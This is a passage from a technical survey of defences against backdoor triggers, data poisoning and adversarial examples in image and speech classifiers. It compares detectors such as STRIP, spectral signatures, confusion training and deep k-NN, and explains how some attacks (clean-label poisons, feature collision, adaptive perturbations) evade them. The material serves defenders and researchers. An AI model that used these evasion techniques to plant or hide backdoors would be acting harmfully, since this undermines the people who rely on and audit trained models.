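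Wang, Dong and colleagues' explanation for this is that most adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift of the boundary can put the image back on the original side. The same explanation applies to ordinary mistakes. Unaltered test images that the digit classifier got wrong changed label in 15% of copies, more often than the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. A high score therefore indicates that a prediction is easily changed, whether or not an attacker altered the image.

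### Steady predictions as a sign of triggers

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, disturb the input much more strongly. They blend it with each of N randomly chosen clean images, usually 100, and measure how uncertain the model is about the blends. If yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n, the score is the average entropy

H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is 0 if the model is certain, 1 if it is evenly split between two classes and 3.3 if it is evenly split between ten. A blend of a frog image and a truck image usually leaves the model unsure. If the frog image also carries a trigger, the trigger is still visible in the blend and the model confidently predicts the attacker's label, so low entropy indicates an attack.

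The defender can set the threshold using only clean inputs, by measuring their entropy and choosing the value that 1% of them fall below. With that threshold, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits that had a small white square as the trigger, and no triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. With one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, while the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

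Gao and colleagues' score is the average entropy of the separate predictions, with no comparison of their labels, although they describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model confidently classified blends of a clean digit as 5, 3 and 0, the score would be close to 0 even though the labels differ. This may be why clean digits had an average entropy of only about 0.2, against about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 images, and why clean digits were harder to separate from poisoned ones.

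Other tests use different disturbances:

- SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values by several factors and measures how many of the scaled copies keep the original label. A high share marks a triggered input.
- *IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies some of the model's parameters instead of the pixels. Confidence that holds up across the amplified models marks a triggered input.
- TeCo, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, introduced, corrupts the image with effects such as noise and blur at increasing severity. For each effect it records the severity at which the label first changes, and the score is the spread of these severities. A large spread marks a triggered input, because a trigger may survive one effect and disappear under another.

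*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes versions of these tests for object detectors, which detect a trigger when the same boxes and labels persist after each disturbance. Jin and colleagues adapted dropout to triggered inputs as they had adapted their weight-noise test, by strengthening the disturbance and reversing the direction.

### Why the direction reverses

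In a model with one input variable and one decision boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ flips the label of an input at distance d from the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If an adversarial example lies just across the boundary at distance 0.1, a clean input at distance 1 and a triggered input at distance 4, the noise flips the adversarial example's label more often than the clean input's and the triggered input's label less often.

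| Input | Distance | Flips at σ = 0.2 | Flips at σ = 1 | Flips at σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Clean | 1 | 0.00003% | 16% | 37% |
| Triggered | 4 | 0% | 0.003% | 9% |

If the defender adds noise with σ = 1 to 20 copies of each input and flags the input when the prediction flips on at least seven of them, this catches 89% of adversarial examples at distance 0.1 and wrongly flags 2.9% of clean inputs at distance 1. It catches practically no triggered inputs, because over 99.9% of them show no flips. Their AUROC is about 0.02, which means the score usually ranks them as less suspicious than clean inputs.

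The defender could also flag inputs with no flips. This catches almost every triggered input, but 3.2% of clean inputs also have no flips in 20 tries, so the false positive rate roughly doubles, to 6.1%. More noisy copies would reduce these chance errors but would not help with clean inputs that are far from the boundary, such as an unusually clear photograph. At distance 3, a clean input has an 87% chance of showing no flips even in 100 tries, and the detector would then flag it as triggered.

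The table also shows why a single noise level is poorly suited to detecting both adversarial and triggered inputs. Light noise separates adversarial examples from clean inputs, but predictions on clean and triggered inputs stay equally steady. Detecting triggered inputs requires noise strong enough to change the predictions on clean ones. Through experiments on handwritten digits, Jin and colleagues also settled on two noise settings, 0.3 for adversarial examples and 0.65 for triggered inputs. Their combined detector runs the light test first and applies the heavier one to whatever passes, so it raises false alarms from both tests.

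Unlike the input in this example, a real image can be changed in many thousands of directions. Yu and colleagues point out that predictions on natural images are stable under random noise, even though the images are close to a decision boundary in a few directions, which an attacker can find with gradients. A random step rarely goes in one of those directions. Adding noise therefore measures how much of the space around an image belongs to another class, which can differ from the distance to the nearest boundary.

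### Adversarial examples pushed deep into the wrong class

An attacker who expects a noise test can avoid it. Yu and colleagues added the average change in prediction under noise (Δ) to the attacker's objective, so that the search favoured adversarial images whose predictions stayed stable under noise. When they ran this attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, Δ for the adversarial images began to overlap with Δ for clean ones after about 100 steps, and then fell below it.

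In the full tests, with the attacker using the largest step size, the noise test caught 6.6% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%. A score unrelated to the attack would have caught 20%, so these images had become steadier under noise than most clean ones, a reversal that occurred without any backdoor. Feature squeezing caught fewer than 1% when the attacker optimised against it.

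To catch such images, Yu and colleagues also run an adversarial attack on the input and count the gradient steps it takes to reach another, randomly chosen class. An image pushed deep into the wrong class needs many more steps than a clean one, so a high count marks an attack. This test caught 72% of the images made with the largest step size. With a smaller step size, the attack reduced Δ less, and the noise test caught 59% while the step count caught 21%. A detector that flagged an image if it failed any of the tests caught at least 49% in every setting, again at a false positive rate of 20%. It did far better than feature squeezing, but it raised too many false alarms for most uses, and checking a clean image took about five seconds.

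The step count may also detect triggered inputs, with a high count still treated as suspicious. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) adds an adversarial perturbation to each image and treats an unchanged label as a sign of a trigger. It reports detection rates above 99.6% on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and proposes the same test for filtering training data. Yu and colleagues did not try their step count on triggered inputs, but it also treats resistance to a deliberate attack as suspicious. They warn against using their detector on CIFAR-10, where clean images tolerated only a tenth as much noise as on ImageNet and lie further from the decision boundaries.

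### Triggers that do not survive the disturbance

A network's response to a triggered input is steady only as long as the trigger still works. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measured how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when noise is added to the input. They took 1,000 images and added a trigger, a white square of 5 by 5 pixels, to a copy of each. At a noise level of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the outputs changed slightly less for the triggered images than for the clean ones. At 256, which wipes out the picture, they changed much more for the triggered images. With the same model and trigger, the noise level therefore determined which images produced the larger change.

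Pu and colleagues argue that faint triggers break even under weak noise, so their detector uses noise strong enough to destroy any trigger and treats a large change as a sign of an attack. They report F1 scores above 0.998 for four kinds of trigger on two datasets. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. These results need confirmation because the paper is a draft that lists a fuller account of the experiments as future work. The detector sorts a whole set of examples into two clusters, so it cannot judge a single input.

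In the same tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an F1 score of 0.99 on the white square but 0.74 on a faint second image blended into the picture, 0.68 on an artificial reflection and 0.65 on a periodic signal. A detector that flagged every image would score 0.67 if half the test images carried a trigger. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that neither STRIP nor TeCo gave any net protection on CIFAR-10 against WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image.

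Gao and colleagues had reported better results on faint triggers. STRIP missed 0.1% of inputs with a small, 90% transparent trigger, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It also caught every input with a cartoon cat that covered the whole image at 70% transparency. But with the cat, the lowest entropy of a clean image was 0.0035 and the highest of a triggered one was 0.0024. With the opaque trigger described earlier, the two had differed by a factor of more than three million. A slightly fainter trigger or a different model could close the small gap seen with the cat, which may explain why Pu and colleagues got worse results.

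Blending can also erase a trigger that is easy to see. In one example from *MISA* (2021), the other image happened to be white where the trigger was, so the trigger was no longer recognisable in the blend and the model stopped predicting the attacker's label. Some triggers in the main part of a traffic sign gave higher entropy than clean images, whereas STRIP relies on triggered images giving lower entropy. The entropy distributions for clean and triggered images overlapped so much that there might be no single threshold that separates them.

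Some triggers depend on the rest of the image to work. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in which the trigger caused seven kinds of picture, such as cats and airplanes, to be classified as horses. It worked on 98% of those pictures but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. STRIP's blending disturbs the original object as well as the trigger, so a cat with the trigger may no longer look enough like a cat to activate the backdoor. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender with some triggered examples could probably tell the two kinds of image apart, but that STRIP appears ineffective without such examples.

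### Looking for both directions

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks speech recordings for predictions that are either unusually stable or unusually unstable. It mixes each recording with other people's speech at three volume ratios, which should change the prediction for a clean recording but often not for a triggered one. It also applies 11 mild distortions, such as background noise, room echo and small changes of speed, which should leave a clean prediction unchanged but can disable a trigger that depends on an exact sound. For each kind of disturbance, a detector trained only on clean recordings learns how often their predicted labels normally change, and the final score combines the two results. The method uses 26 extra predictions per recording and needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP needs the class probabilities.

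They tested STEP on a model that recognises 251 speakers, with seven triggers and a poisoning rate of 20%. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 1.000 | 0.088 | 1.000 |
| Environmental sound | 1.000 | 0.103 | 0.999 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 1.000 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Altered spectrum | 0.916 | 0.164 | 0.973 |
| Audio effect over the whole recording | 0.884 | 0.210 | 0.950 |
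| Emotional tone of voice | 0.766 | 0.130 | 0.977 |
| Room echo | 0.762 | 0.048 | 0.957 |

STRIP did as well as STEP on triggers that are added sounds, which still activate the backdoor when the recording is mixed with other audio, but much worse on triggers that transform the whole recording. STEP does better because it uses two kinds of disturbance. It distorts the recording mildly, which rarely changes the label of clean speech, so a changed label suggests a fragile trigger. It also mixes the recording with other audio, which often changes the label of clean speech, so an unchanged label suggests a robust trigger. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested only triggered inputs, but the mild distortions resemble the tests for adversarial examples and might detect some of those too.

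TeCo's ranking was reversed for six of the seven triggers. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to corruptions that damaged clean speech more than they damaged the triggers. This fits how TeCo scores inputs. If a triggered recording keeps its label under every corruption, there is no spread in the severities at which the label changes, so the recording looks clean. Ordinary speech changes label at various severities and looks suspicious. Flipping the score would raise the AUROC for room echo from 0.05 to 0.95 but lower it for the ultrasonic tone from 0.85 to 0.15, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether to flip it.

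SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.50 on every trigger because the speech model adjusted all recordings to the same volume before classifying them, which cancelled the scaling. On another speech system without this adjustment, its AUROC was above 0.98. A defender should therefore check whether a model's preprocessing removes the disturbance before judging a detector by its results on other models.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues disturb the weights and measure the model's loss instead of counting label changes. They draw many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favouring those that still work well on trusted examples, and record the loss on each input under every set. They score each input by how closely its loss correlates with the losses of the trusted examples, and flag it as an attack if the score is low. The idea is that if the model processes inputs in the same way, their losses should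 rise and fall together as the weights change.

They chose correlation because the losses of abnormal inputs tended to vary more than those of clean ones, which would have distorted a score based on covariance. Jin and colleagues found that triggered inputs held steady under weight noise, which seems to conflict with this result, but they added random noise and counted label changes. The weight changes here are limited to ones that clean predictions can tolerate. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor depends mostly on weights that hardly affect clean predictions, and those are the weights their sampling can change most. Whether triggered inputs vary more or less than clean ones may therefore depend on which weights the defender disturbs as well as on how strongly.

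## Using patterns that only a training set shows

Most of the detectors described so far judge each example alone or against clean ones. Someone filtering a training set can also compare suspect examples with one another and watch how a network learns them. Several of the best-known poison detectors depend on these methods, but a defender who receives a single adversarial example at run time can't use them.

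### What each defender can see

| | Filtering a training set | Triggered input at run time | Adversarial example at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples available together | The whole set, often with many poisons | Usually one | Usually one |
| Label | One per example, possibly false | Only the model's prediction | Only the model's prediction |
| Control of training | Full | None, or too late | None, or too late |
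| Model | Usually trained on the poisons | Has learned the trigger | Has never seen the attack |
| Clean reference set | Sometimes missing | Usually available | Usually available |

Poisons that share a trigger can stand out as a group even if none of them looks odd alone. Labels let the curator compare each example with others that should resemble it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call control of training the defender's "home field" advantage, because the attacker can't interfere with what the defender does after receiving the data. A test by Pan and colleagues gives some idea of how much this advantage helps. An attacker who knew the architecture of their detector, ASSET, could alter patched poisons so that it caught only 61% of them instead of 99.5%. When the defender used an architecture the attacker hadn't planned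 for, ASSET caught 99.7%.

The curator may have only the suspect data, with no clean reference set. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders take and label some photographs themselves. The curator may also lack a model that hasn't learned the poison. A network trained on the suspect data usually gives the poisons their listed labels, but it has also learned to recognise the trigger, and many detectors look for signs of that.

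### Finding a group within a class

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and take the activations f(xᵢ) of all examples with the same label. They subtract the class mean f̄ and find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class varies most. The score of each example is its squared projection on that direction:

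τᵢ = ((f(xᵢ) − f̄) · v)²

The defense then removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and retrains the network from scratch.

Suppose a class has 100 clean images and two features. The first feature is 1 or −1 and the second is 3 or −3, with 25 images at each of the four combinations. The attacker adds ten poisons at (10, 0), which moves the mean to (0.91, 0). The squared deviations from the mean sum to 1,009 for the first feature and 900 for the second, and the features are uncorrelated, so v points along the first. Each poison scores (10 − 0.91)², or about 83, and no clean image scores above 4.

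If the attacker adds only one poison at (10, 0), the sums are 199 and 900, and v points along the second feature. The poison has the average value of that feature, so its score drops from the highest in the class to 0, even though the image and its position are the same. Every clean image scores 9.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the means of the clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart. Let ε be the fraction of the class that is poisoned, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, there is a threshold with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisons below it. The required distance is about 8σ when poisons make up 10% of the class, 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since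 the ten poisons above separate perfectly at a distance of 10, although the condition requires 24.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisons to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. One round of filtering left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisons, and at most 7 of the 500. In the case with 57 left, retraining after filtering reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained without poisons was 1.2%. The same method failed on raw pixels. Their explanation is that the trigger alone predicts the label, so training strengthens it in the network's features.

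Filtering discards clean images even when it works. As written, the algorithm treats every class alike, so a defender who expects 250 poisons discards 375 images from each of ten classes. At least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean. The retrained networks still had an accuracy of 92–93%.

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method splits each class into two groups. They reduce the activations of the last hidden layer to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, then apply k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this put 99.97% of examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% when they clustered raw pixels. They also added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them as negative, and the clustering separated these from the real negative reviews without error.

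But k-means always returns two clusters, even if the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- Size. Most classes with 15% poison split 15 to 85, while clean classes split more evenly. But the clean 4s split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71.
- Fit. The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
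- Retraining. They trained a new network without the suspect cluster and had it classify the removed examples. They then divided the number that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

The retraining test worked best but takes the most computation. It uses labels and control of training, neither of which is available for a single run-time input. A person can also inspect the smaller cluster. The average image of one cluster labelled as speed-limit signs was recognisably a stop sign with a sticker.

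### Watching the network learn

A trigger is often easier to learn than a real object, so a network may fit the poisons first. ABL, a training defence that Pan and colleagues adapted as a detector, flags examples whose loss is unusually low early in training. It caught 93% of poisons made by blending in a second image, but only 28% of those made with WaNet, the slight warp that also defeated STRIP. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out that networks need more epochs (passes through the data) to learn triggers that vary from image to image, so the loss on these poisons doesn't fall early.

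A defender who uses the whole loss curve doesn't have to assume that the network learns poisons quickly. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) introduces BaDLoss, which records every example's loss at every epoch. It compares these curves with those of a few examples known to be clean and discards the examples whose curves differ most from the clean ones. In principle, this can catch poisons that the network learns unusually slowly as well as unusually fast.

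In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present Telltale, a detector that needs no clean examples. They found that the loss curves of poisoned and clean examples overlap too much to separate directly. Telltale therefore keeps only the part of each curve after the network has converged and converts it into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the loss fluctuates at different frequencies. It then groups the spectra with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that can leave outliers ungrouped and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. This matters because a clean dataset should form one cluster, which k-means would split. They report that Telltale caught at least 95.5% of poisons in every test and flagged at most 0.61% of clean examples. The tests included audio, text and regression, where a model predicts a number and there are no classes to compare.

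### Training a network to expose the poisons

Qi and colleagues argue that defenders shouldn't wait for poisons to behave differently. In their method, confusion training, the defender deliberately spoils what the network has learned about clean images, so that it still fits only the poisons. It starts from a network trained on the suspect data. At each step, the defender takes one batch from that data and one from a small clean set, gives the clean batch random wrong labels, and trains on

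[loss on the suspect batch + (λ − 1) · loss on the mislabelled batch] / λ

where λ is above 2, so the mislabelled batch counts for more. The wrong labels are new each time, which prevents the network from memorising them. They contradict everything the network knows about ordinary cats and trucks, but none of the mislabelled images contains the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the attacker's label survives. At the end, the defender flags every training example to which the network still gives its listed label. A correct answer is therefore the sign of an attack.

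Qi and colleagues tested this method against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, using 2,000 clean images on CIFAR-10. For every attack, the method caught at least 94% of the poisons on average and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean examples. With only 250 clean images, the false positive rate sometimes exceeded 20%, because a set that small doesn't represent ordinary images well enough to disrupt everything the network has learned about them. Results were stable with the ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 networks but varied widely with VGG16 and DenseNet121.

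ASSET, which Pan and colleagues proposed, pulls a network in two directions. It needs a clean set, which can be unlabelled, and they used 1,000 images. On this set, the network learns to make its outputs z₁ to z_k for the k classes as equal as possible, by reducing their variance

(1/k) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

where z̄ is their mean. On the suspect data, it learns to increase the same variance. For clean images, the two effects roughly cancel out. Nothing in the clean set counteracts the second effect for the poisons, so they end up with a high variance and the defender flags them. If the suspect data have labels, Pan and colleagues increase the ordinary classification loss instead, which works faster.

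This simple version fails if poisons are rare, because most batches then contain hardly any. It also fails if the attack takes long to learn, because the network has time to memorise both sets. ASSET therefore adds an inner step in which a small network picks the most suspicious examples in each batch, and only these go into the second half of the training.

### How the methods fail

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of poisons that five of the detectors caught.

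| Training method and attack (poisoning rate) | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ABL | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: patch (5%) | 95.6 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| From scratch: slight warp (10%) | 0.6 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 95.8 | 90.7 |
| From scratch: different trigger for each image (1%) | 0.0 | 11.0 | 55.2 | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| From scratch: Narcissus (0.05%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 |
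| Self-supervised: invisible frequency trigger (1%) | 1.2 | 36.8 | 20.2 | not applicable | 97.4 |
| Fine-tuning all layers: patch (20%) | 82.3 | 21.6 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer: blended image (20%) | 11.6 | 0.6 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 99.2 |

Activation clustering's 90.5% detection rate for the patch overstates how well it did, because it also flagged 40% of the clean images. A defender who discarded the smaller cluster in every class, whether or not the class was poisoned, would expect a false positive rate of about 40%.

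Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose faint trigger resembles the features of the target class. Confusion training detected none of its poisons, probably because disrupting what the network has learned about that class also disrupts what it has learned about the trigger.

Self-supervised learning uses unlabelled images, so confusion training can't work, and spectral signatures and activation clustering can no longer examine the images class by class. Fine-tuning starts with features from earlier training on clean data. Pan and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images overlap more in this feature space, since the network has less need to form new features around the trigger.

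Very low and very high poisoning rates cause different problems for detectors. When Pan and colleagues added a patch to 25 of 50,000 images, spectral signatures missed all 25 and activation clustering missed 22. Confusion training missed one, and ASSET missed none. When half the dataset was poisoned, confusion training missed all 25,000 poisoned images, while ASSET missed four.

The spectral score can fail when poisons are common. If poisons make up a share p of the class and lie at a distance D from the clean images along v, the class mean lies at a distance pD from the clean images. Clean images then score around p²D² and poisons around (1 − p)²D². The scores are equal when half the class is poisoned, and above that clean images score higher. A poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 can bring a class to about this point, because 5,000 poisons with the same label roughly equal the number of clean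 images in that class. Activation clustering has the same weakness, as the poisons may no longer form the smaller cluster. When Yuan and colleagues tested both methods at this rate, activation clustering caught none of the patched poisons and spectral signatures caught 17%. They attribute the failure of activation clustering to the high poisoning rate.

A defender may not notice any of these failures. Spectral signatures remove a preset number of examples, whether or not they are poisoned. With the blended image and last-layer fine-tuning, confusion training flagged nothing, which is also the correct result for a clean dataset. Accuracy on clean images remains high, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate. A high detection rate can also be misleading. At a poisoning rate of 5%, spectral signatures caught 95.6% of the patched poisons, but 109 of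 the 2,500 remained and the attack on the retrained network still worked 48% of the time.

ASSET's lead in this comparison is also disputed. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 against 12 attacks, it caught 20% of poisons on average and wrongly flagged 35% of clean images. They suspect this was partly because they used a different network. They also gave the detectors ten clean images per class, so ASSET may have had 100 clean images instead of 1,000. Gao, Peng and colleagues report that ASSET flags too many examples when the dataset is clean and fails on partial backdoors, where the trigger works only on inputs from a chosen class. In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own method did best, so none of them settles which detector a curator should choose.

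Yuan and colleagues' own detector measures gradients instead of activations, because a network maps the poisoned and clean images of the target class to similar activations even though the images look very different. The detector computes how the output for that class would change with the activations, and compares the direction of this gradient with that of a known clean image. On CIFAR-10, it caught 97% of poisons on average and flagged 0.2% of clean images. It still needs the whole class at once, because it first looks for classes whose gradients point in unusually varied directions.

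### Adversarial examples, alone and in groups

Methods that track a network's learning cannot be applied directly to an ordinary adversarial example, because the network never trained on it, so it has no loss curve. A defender could add the example to the training set under its predicted label and retrain, but that would take a full training run for each input.

Confusion training could be adapted to detect triggered inputs. A defender who still has the training data could keep the confused network and compare its prediction on each new input with the normal network's. The predictions should match on a triggered input, because both networks have learned the trigger, and usually differ on a clean one. Confusion training disrupts the normal network's ordinary features, which adversarial examples exploit, so the predictions would probably differ on an adversarial example too, and it would be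 classified as clean. This is an inference, since Qi and colleagues tested only the filtering of training data.

The group methods have a similar problem with a single input. In the worked example, a lone poison scored 0, and a lone adversarial example in the same position would also score 0. Even several adversarial examples may not share a pattern, because attackers usually compute a separate perturbation for each input.

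Universal perturbations are an exception, since the attacker adds one pattern to many images. Suppose a defender stores run-time inputs and groups them by predicted class. Ten images that the pattern has moved to (10, 0) would get the same spectral scores as the ten poisons, because the scores depend only on where the points are. But a real network might not place them so far from the clean images. Training on poisons strengthens the trigger in the features, which is why spectral signatures worked on features but not on raw pixels. A clean network has had no such training, so a universal perturbation may move images into the middle of the wrong class, where they don't form a separate group.

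The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested an attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation limited to low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, their own detector caught 99.8% of these poisons and ABL caught 45%, while spectral signatures and activation clustering caught almost none. So a pattern of this kind can produce a detectable group once a network has trained on it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also did badly against most other triggers at that poisoning rate, so their failures here are weak evidence about universal perturbations. The result doesn't show whether the group would be visible in a network that had never trained on the pattern.

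Attacks are also likely to make up a smaller share of run-time inputs than poisoned examples do of a poisoned class. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, all aimed at one of ten equally common classes, they make up 0.1% of the inputs in that class. The proof for spectral signatures would then require a distance of 77σ. The attacker can also spread the requests over time or mix several patterns. By the time a group has formed, the defender has already answered the first requests, although finding the group could still help to block the attacker or repair the model.

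ASSET might suit such a store of inputs better than the other methods, because it needs no labels and can find rare attacks. A defender would train it on a clean set and the stored inputs, which would replace the suspect training set. Pan and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if the stored attacks share something the network can learn.

Some poisoning attacks also lack a shared pattern. Spectral signatures caught none of the poisons when each image had a different trigger, and they would probably do no better on a batch of separately computed adversarial examples. This kind of detector's success may depend more on whether the altered examples move the network's features in a common direction than on whether the attacker placed them in the training data or sent them at run time.

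## Catching poisons built from adversarial perturbations

Some attackers compute poisons in much the same way as adversarial examples. They start with a correctly labelled image and use a network's gradients to find a small perturbation that changes how the network represents it. Detectors for the two attacks should therefore be most likely to share signals on these poisons. Deep k-nearest neighbours, a method for checking test inputs, catches some of them almost perfectly once adapted to training data. But the adapted version relies on each image's label, which a test input doesn't have.

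### How attackers make these poisons

In the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, known as feature collision, the poisoned dog lies almost on top of the target fish in feature space. The attacker needs to know the victim's network, because two images that coincide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, wanted poisons that also work on unknown networks. Their convex polytope attack perturbs several images, such as five ships, until they surround a target frog t in feature space. The frog's activations are then a weighted average of the poisons':

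f(t) = Σ cⱼ f(xⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

A classifier's last layer is linear, so the margin of "ship" over "frog" for the target frog is the same weighted average of the margins for the poisons. If training makes the margin positive for all five poisons, it is also positive for the target.

Fowl and colleagues, whose poisons are ordinary adversarial examples, chose perturbations δᵢ to

maximise Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ)

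where L is the loss, F the output of a clean network with parameters θ*, and yᵢ the correct label. With no pixel changed by more than 8/255, a network trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images was right on 6.25% of clean test images, compared with 94.56% after clean training and 10% for guessing. Random noise of the same size only lowered accuracy to 90.52%.

If the attacker perturbs dogs towards cats and keeps the label "dog", the poisoned network learns that cat features mean "dog" and then labels clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues checked this by giving each altered image the label that the clean network predicted for it. Training on these labels raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. A defender can't easily relabel images this way, because it requires the clean network, and anyone who has that network probably has clean data already.

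Unlearnable examples are images perturbed so that a network trained on them learns little of use. Researchers proposed them so that people could publish photographs without making them useful for training. The best-known method reverses the adversarial objective by choosing perturbations that minimise the loss. Each image then contains an easy cue to its label, and the network learns these cues instead of the content.

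### From checking predictions to checking labels

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, designed a test of whether the training data supports a network's prediction. At each layer λ, they find the k training examples with activations closest to the input's and list their labels, Ω_λ. The score for a candidate label j is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

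α(x, j) = Σ over λ of |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

For each candidate label, the method then calculates the share of held-out clean examples whose scores for their correct labels are at least as high as the input's score for that candidate. It predicts the label with the largest share and calls this share the prediction's credibility. Low credibility suggests an attack.

Suppose a network has four layers, k is 5, and an attacker has altered a stop sign so that the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. From the first layer to the last, 5, 4, 2 and 0 of the neighbours are stop signs, and the rest are speed-limit signs. The score is 0 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 for "stop" and 5 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 11 for "speed limit". If three of 100 held-out examples score at least 9 and one scores at least 11, the method predicts "stop", the correct label, with a credibility of 0.03, which marks the input as suspicious.

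On traffic signs, the method raised accuracy from 3.0% to 74.5% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only from 6.5% to 13.6% against an iterative gradient attack. Most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, but for the gradient attacks, the network's own confidence in its wrong answer was often above 0.9.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter for training data:

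1. Pass every training image through a network and record its activations in the second-to-last layer.
2. For each image, find its k nearest neighbours and their most common label.
3. Delete the image if its own label is different.
4. Train on the images that remain.

One of their test sets had 50 images in each of ten classes, including five poisoned ships around a target frog. Suppose the poisons are closer to one another than to the clean frogs, and the other ships are far away. With k = 4, a poison's neighbours are the other four poisons, all labelled "ship", so the filter keeps it. With k = 12, the vote is eight to four for "frog" and the filter deletes the poison. It also does so with k = 50, where the vote is 46 to 4.

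A very large k causes false alarms. A clean frog image has only 49 other frog images to vote for it. With k = 120, its neighbours could include all 50 images of a similar class, such as birds, and the filter would delete the frog image.

Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. The defender doesn't need to know the number of poisons, as long as k is more than twice that number. In their tests, accuracy fell slightly when k exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times. A small class may have too few clean images to outvote the poisons. The filter became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Copying images from the small class until the sizes matched restored nearly perfect protection.

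The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% of clean images when k was set to the class size of 5,000. Against convex polytopes, with k = 50, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of clean images, or about 4.2 clean images per poison. None of the attacks succeeded on the filtered data.

### Why the label matters

Suppose an attacker perturbs an image of a ship until a clean network represents it as a frog. In a training set, the image is labelled "ship" but its neighbours in feature space are labelled "frog", so a vote among the neighbours exposes it. At test time, the same image would be an adversarial example with no label. The defender would have to compare the vote with the model's prediction instead. Both would be "frog", so the comparison wouldn't reveal the image even though its position in feature space hasn't changed.

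This is why Papernot and McDaniel also examine earlier layers, where the image may still resemble a ship. But an attacker can target those layers too, and they tested an attack that moves an image's first-layer activations towards those of an image from another class. This is essentially feature collision at a different layer. The attack fooled the method on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, although many of the altered images also became ambiguous to people. A vote on the last layer could still work at run time if each input came with an independent label, such as the category a seller gives to a product photo.

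Distance alone is a less reliable signal than a vote among nearest neighbours. Peri and colleagues also tried removing the images furthest from the mean of their labelled class, which caught 509 of the 510 convex polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature collision poisons.

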